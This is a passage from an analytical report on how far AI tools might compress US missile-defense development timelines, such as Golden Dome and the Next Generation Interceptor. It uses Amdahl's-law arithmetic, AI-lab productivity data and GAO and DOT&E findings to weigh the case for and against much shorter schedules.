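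In a report on the fiscal 2026 budget, lawmakers said the Pentagon had not given them Golden Dome's cost, schedule, performance measures or final design. Without performance measures, nobody outside the program can say in advance what the first stage must do to count as operational.

Guetlein has also kept the contents of the first stage flexible. He told senators that he would deliver by mid-2028 even if he had to change plans and use different technologies (Seck 2026, *Golden Dome has 'pathways to pivot' if delays arise, general says*). MDA met its 2004 deadline for GMD in a similar way, by starting with five interceptors. Officials will be under pressure to do the same, because even supporters treat the date as a test of the program. Representative Jeff Crank, who co-chairs the House Golden Dome Caucus, said in January 2026 that he worried missing the date would endanger the whole effort.

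## How much of the timeline could AI remove?

AI can now do in days some engineering work that used to take experts years. Missile defense programs also involve work such as casting rocket motors, pouring concrete and waiting for a test range, and there is much less evidence that AI speeds those up. The four systems behind the base rates all reached the field before modern AI existed, so their histories can help show how a program's time divides between the two kinds of work, but not how fast AI would do the engineering.

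### The arithmetic

Suppose AI speeds up part of a program and leaves the rest alone. Then:

new time = fixed part + (compressible part ÷ speed-up)

AI could shorten only the part of the timeline spent on work it can speed up. This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

Take a ten-year program in which 40 percent of the time is compressible and AI does that work ten times faster. Six years stay fixed and the other four shrink to 0.4, so the program takes 6.4 years. If 80 percent is compressible, two years stay fixed and eight shrink to 0.8, which gives 2.8 years. The table shows the length in years for other combinations:

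| Compressible share | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 40% | 8.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Once AI makes work ten times faster, further speedups save little time, so people who disagree about the result mostly disagree about how much of the program AI can speed up. At lower speeds, both the speedup and the share of the work it applies to matter. If AI doubles the speed of 80 percent of a ten-year program, the program takes six years, the same as if AI did 40 percent of it instantly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes the same limit in AI research, where tasks that are hard to automate make up a growing share of researchers' work.

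The formula treats tasks as if they happened one after another. When they overlap, speeding up a task saves time only if something else is waiting for it. Faster software development would not have opened the Aegis site in Poland sooner, because the delay was in construction.

### What AI does in each phase

| Phase | Where AI helps or could help | Evidence of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analysis, calculations, comparing many options | Moderate, but from AI research, not weapons |
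| Software | Writing code, finding bugs, proving that code is safe | Strong for well-specified tasks |
| Simulation | Writing models, running them, studying the results | Indirect, from software |
| Hardware manufacture | Inspecting parts, planning production | Little |
| Flight test | Analyzing data between flights | Little |
| Site construction | Drafting plans and environmental reviews | Little |
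| Training | Creating realistic simulated attacks | Little |
| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | Claims of faster reviews, without figures |

The best measurements come from AI companies studying their own work. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often its agents finish research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

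These success rates don't directly show how much time the agents save. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, credited people with every idea they considered central. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting, although researchers can now test some experimental tools in one day instead of several.

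An OpenAI survey allows a rough estimate of the overall speed-up. It asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If 60 percent of a team with the agents produces as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.6). At that speed, the ten-year program takes 8.4 years if 40 percent of it is compressible and 6.8 years if 80 percent is. The estimate rests on researchers' opinions rather than measured output, and the agents are improving quickly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that the length of task AI can reliably complete in real research has grown far more slowly than prominent forecasts predicted.

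AI is also unusually well suited to AI research, because researchers can test most of their ideas on a computer. Kill vehicle designers also need vacuum chambers, thruster firings and flight tests.

#### Software

Software offers the clearest savings. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never writing outside its own memory, used to take experts years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Claude first turned the libraries' existing tests into precise mathematical statements, and a separate program then checked its proofs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

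AI can save a great deal of time when a task is purely digital and its goal is exact. Anthropic had expected it to take several years to convert the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in number theory, into a form computers can check. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that an internal model did it in 11 days, with only occasional human guidance. If "several years" means three, that is about a hundred times faster.

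A weapon's software is harder to verify than a theorem because someone has to state what the software should do. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people start using a program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to find 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. Reviewing the code, Claude found 11 when it had to infer the rule and 20 when the researchers supplied it. AI could probably have caught the drifting clock in the Patriot batteries of 1991 if someone had written down that the clock must stay accurate however long the system runs.

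The MDA record suggests that software accounts for a modest part of the delay. The official causes of THAAD's and GMD's 14 failed intercept tests include only one software error and one wrong software setting. Steps other than writing code can also hold up an upgrade. MDA delivered new software for its radar in Alaska a year early, according to Collins, but a major version of the Aegis software was still waiting for installation a year after the Navy certified it.

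#### Hardware, sites and people

AI could help with manufacturing by spotting debris in a seeker or a missing lockwire, both of which have ruined interceptors. But workers have built GMD's kill vehicles by hand, and MDA says the replacement interceptor's biggest delay has come from difficulty producing its rocket motor, which AI does not yet make.

AI could shorten flight testing somewhat by speeding up the analysis of each flight's data. This would remove one reason for the long gaps between GMD tests, but not the shortages of interceptors, targets and range time.

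Construction is harder to speed up. On Guam, MDA has begun three construction projects and plans three more for 2027, after a long environmental review. AI could draft much of such a review, but officials would still need time to consult and decide. Training probably affects the schedule least, because soldiers can train while other work continues. In fiscal 2025, MDA completed the first training on new equipment for the eighth THAAD battery while also delivering the battery's ground hardware for testing.

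Collins told the House in April 2026 that MDA was using AI tools in "battlefield and boardroom processes". The agency is also building AI into the network that links sensors and weapons, to help crews decide which weapon should engage which missile in a large attack. Collins said a cloud-based purchasing system shortens reviews, but he did not say that it uses AI. He gave no figures for time saved. The battlefield use would improve a defense's performance rather than get it built sooner.

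### The Next Generation Interceptor as a test

MDA's closest thing to a trial of these ideas is the Next Generation Interceptor, its first program to use a digital engineering environment. In digital engineering, organizations share computer models of the design instead of sending each other copies of their own documents. This should let them catch flaws before anyone builds hardware. Digital engineering is not the same as AI, but AI tools would need the same shared data and networks.

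The benefits came late. GAO found in June 2024 that:

- MDA took several months longer than planned to approve software for the new environment, which delayed reviews of the companies' work.
- The Pentagon's security agency did not approve some network extensions, so the program had to build new networks it had not planned.
- Staff had no automated way to move data between classified and unclassified systems, which added labor and the risk of putting data in the wrong place.
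- The companies had to convert some digital documents to paper before the government could review them.
- At the 2021 requirements reviews, the companies prepared both digital models and traditional briefing charts because the digital system could not support a full review.

The companies said the delays had cost tens of millions of dollars. Some of the problems have since gone away, and by November 2023 officials were reviewing digital documents without printing them. Both sides already considered the reviews a success in 2021, because having the data at hand let them settle some questions on the spot. The companies still expected to save time eventually and had built those savings into their schedules.

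Most of these problems came from approvals, security rules and equipment that had not arrived, and few concerned engineering. An AI agent that needs to read classified designs would face the same obstacles, and probably stricter ones, since officials would want to know where the data goes. Other weapons programs have not moved much faster. In its July 2026 assessment, GAO reported that few programs had developed a digital twin that fully met GAO's recommended practices, and few were testing a complete digital prototype. A digital twin is a virtual copy that engineers keep up to date with data from the real system.

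The interceptor's schedule also gives a rough estimate of how much of the timeline AI could shorten. The program is planned to take about nine years, from the 2021 contracts to the first delivery in 2030. The design period, which runs until the critical design review planned for late 2026, takes up about five and a half of those years. Roughly one and a half of them are the delay that MDA blames mainly on the rocket motor, which leaves four years of design work, or 44 percent of the total. If AI did all of that work ten times faster, the program would take 5.4 years instead of nine.

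That estimate could be too high, because the four years included physical tests of parts, which AI cannot do much faster. It could also be too low, because the years after the design review will include some work that AI could speed up, such as software updates, simulation and the analysis of flight data. An estimate near 40 percent fits this program better than one near 80 percent, though one program is weak evidence.

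### Can simulation replace flight tests?

If simulation could replace most flight tests, AI could remove a much larger share of the timeline. GMD's intercept tests are so infrequent that each one MDA could safely skip might save more than a year.

MDA already depends heavily on simulation because it cannot stage a large missile attack with real missiles. Independent testers want someone other than a model's developer to accredit it, or confirm that it is good enough for a particular use, before they rely on it. DOT&E said in its report on fiscal 2025 that accreditation was happening faster than before but that "significant gaps remain". For example, nobody had validated the models of intercept debris, and Patriot had no accredited model. Debris matters in a large attack because later interceptors have to find their targets among the fragments from earlier intercepts.

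AI could help with some of the simulation and testing work. It can write simulation code, run many more cases and look for the conditions under which a defense fails. It could also make it cheaper to build the system-wide digital simulation, which MDA stopped funding in fiscal 2024. MDA found many problems in connecting its systems during a rehearsal before the latest ground tests. AI could help it run more rehearsals and catch more of these problems before formal tests begin.

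Engineers can only check a model against measurements of the real system. DOT&E says realistic intercept tests are necessary partly because they supply the data for validating the models, and it wants the tests done before the official simulation runs. More simulation therefore doesn't remove the need for flight tests, although it can help engineers learn more from each one.

GMD's 2010 guidance fault shows the risk of relying on simulation instead of flight tests. A simulation that left out the vibration from the kill vehicle's thrusters would have predicted a hit no matter how many times it was run. But engineers had seen signs of the problem in earlier tests, and AI that compared those records might plausibly have recognized the danger and prevented the failure, even though it could not have replaced the flight.

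The enemy's missiles are another unknown. Engineers can model their own interceptor from its blueprints, but they have to model a foreign decoy from intelligence, which may be wrong.

Simulation is most useful for filling the gaps between conditions that flights have covered and for attacks too large to stage, and least useful for the first flights of new hardware such as the Next Generation Interceptor. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office told GAO that weak simulations would add directly to that interceptor's risk, because MDA plans to rely on simulation instead of flying more tests. Better simulation could probably remove a test or two from a program's later stages, but not the first few intercepts.

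### The case for much shorter timelines

People who expect AI to cut the timeline to two or three years can reasonably argue that even the part treated as fixed could shrink. Past programs spent much of their time recovering from failures, and AI might prevent many of those. THAAD's early misses came from ordinary faults, such as a short circuit and a broken thruster. If thousands of AI engineers had checked every drawing, inspection record and test result, the Army might have avoided several of them. If AI could prevent such faults, it would also shorten the physical work, because engineers would build and fly fewer interceptors before one worked.

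AI that does research could also improve itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that automated AI research could bring very rapid progress, and that a state far ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive military advantage. On that view, the speed of today's agents is a poor guide to the tools engineers will have in five years.

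This is the best argument for short timelines, but in some of the worst cases people had already noticed the fault. Army auditors listed the failings in THAAD's quality control more than a year before its first flight. Specialists warned about the parts in the Redesigned Kill Vehicle years before the Pentagon cancelled it. Managers waived the problems or postponed fixing them because the fixes would have taken time and money. AI could produce better warnings and cheaper fixes, but someone would still have to act on them.

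Robots could shorten the physical work. Forethought, a research group, argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI would first make human workers more productive by directing them, and that robots would later build more robots and factories, so production would keep accelerating. If that happened, manufacturing and construction could be compressed too, and the 80 percent figure would be easy to defend. But a program that starts now will order its motors and dig its foundations within a few years, probably before robots can do most of that work. Qualifying a new factory also takes time, as MDA is finding while it develops a second source for a single motor. The argument is much stronger for a program that starts in the late 2030s.

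A war could remove some of the waiting. A president could order companies to build several designs at once and accept more risk, and Congress could waive environmental reviews. The emergency cases show that engineers can adapt existing equipment within weeks or months. But new interceptors have taken much longer, and Nike-Zeus did not reach the field despite having the highest national priority for years. Haste has often backfired when the technology was not ready. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that joined the Pentagon's five-year route for new weapons between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology. AI might help by maturing the technology sooner, which priority alone does not do.

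The argument that does most damage to the base rate is that future defenses may not resemble past ones.

The four fielded systems all needed a new or heavily modified interceptor, a radar or ships to carry the interceptor, and years of flight tests. A defense made mostly of software would need far less of this. MDA's command network already makes existing weapons more useful this way, by giving them data from one another's radars. AI that allocated interceptors better, or distinguished warheads from decoys using existing sensors, could reach crews in a year or two, or sooner in a war.

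The base rate of 10 or 11 years is the wrong comparison for such upgrades. It remains a reasonable starting point for lasers and for interceptors in orbit, which need new hardware and have little test history. That estimate could be shortened somewhat because the HBTSS satellites were built quickly, but not by much, because the Airborne Laser never entered service.

### The case against

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI is unlikely to end mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack without suffering a devastating reply. To escape it, a state would need to be almost certain that it could destroy or stop nearly all of the other side's weapons. That certainty is especially hard to get with missile defense, because its first full-scale test would be a nuclear war. AI could speed up the engineering without giving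 a president enough confidence to rely on the result.

That argument is strong on deterrence between large nuclear powers but weaker on schedules. A defense against a few North Korean missiles does not have to be nearly perfect to be worth fielding, and AI could bring it into service years earlier. Governments do not always wait for proof that a defense works. The United States fielded GMD with five interceptors and a poor test record.

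Adversaries will use AI too, and could use it to design better decoys, plan attacks that overwhelm particular radars, or find flaws in the defense's software. Collins told the House that MDA must already assume that every missile it faces can maneuver in all phases of flight, and DOT&E has said since fiscal 2021 that threats are developing faster than the targets and models MDA uses to represent them. If AI speeds up both sides equally, the gap between the threats and MDA's targets and models may not close.

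Attackers' timelines have a fixed part too. Attackers have to build new decoys, test them in flight and install them on missiles that may be in silos or at sea. They also have to guess what the defense can do, and software updates can change that between their flight tests. A small nuclear power with few test flights could easily fall behind.

Against a large power, though, the attacker probably keeps the advantage that McNamara described in the 1960s, when he judged that adding decoys took less time than altering a defense to cope with them. Suppose a new defense takes ten years and a countermeasure takes four, and AI speeds up 40 percent of the work on each tenfold. The defense then takes 6.4 years and the countermeasure about 2.6, so the attacker's lead shrinks from six years to 3.8. Even if AI sped up 80 percent of the work on the defense, the defense would take 2.8 years, still slightly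 longer than the countermeasure.
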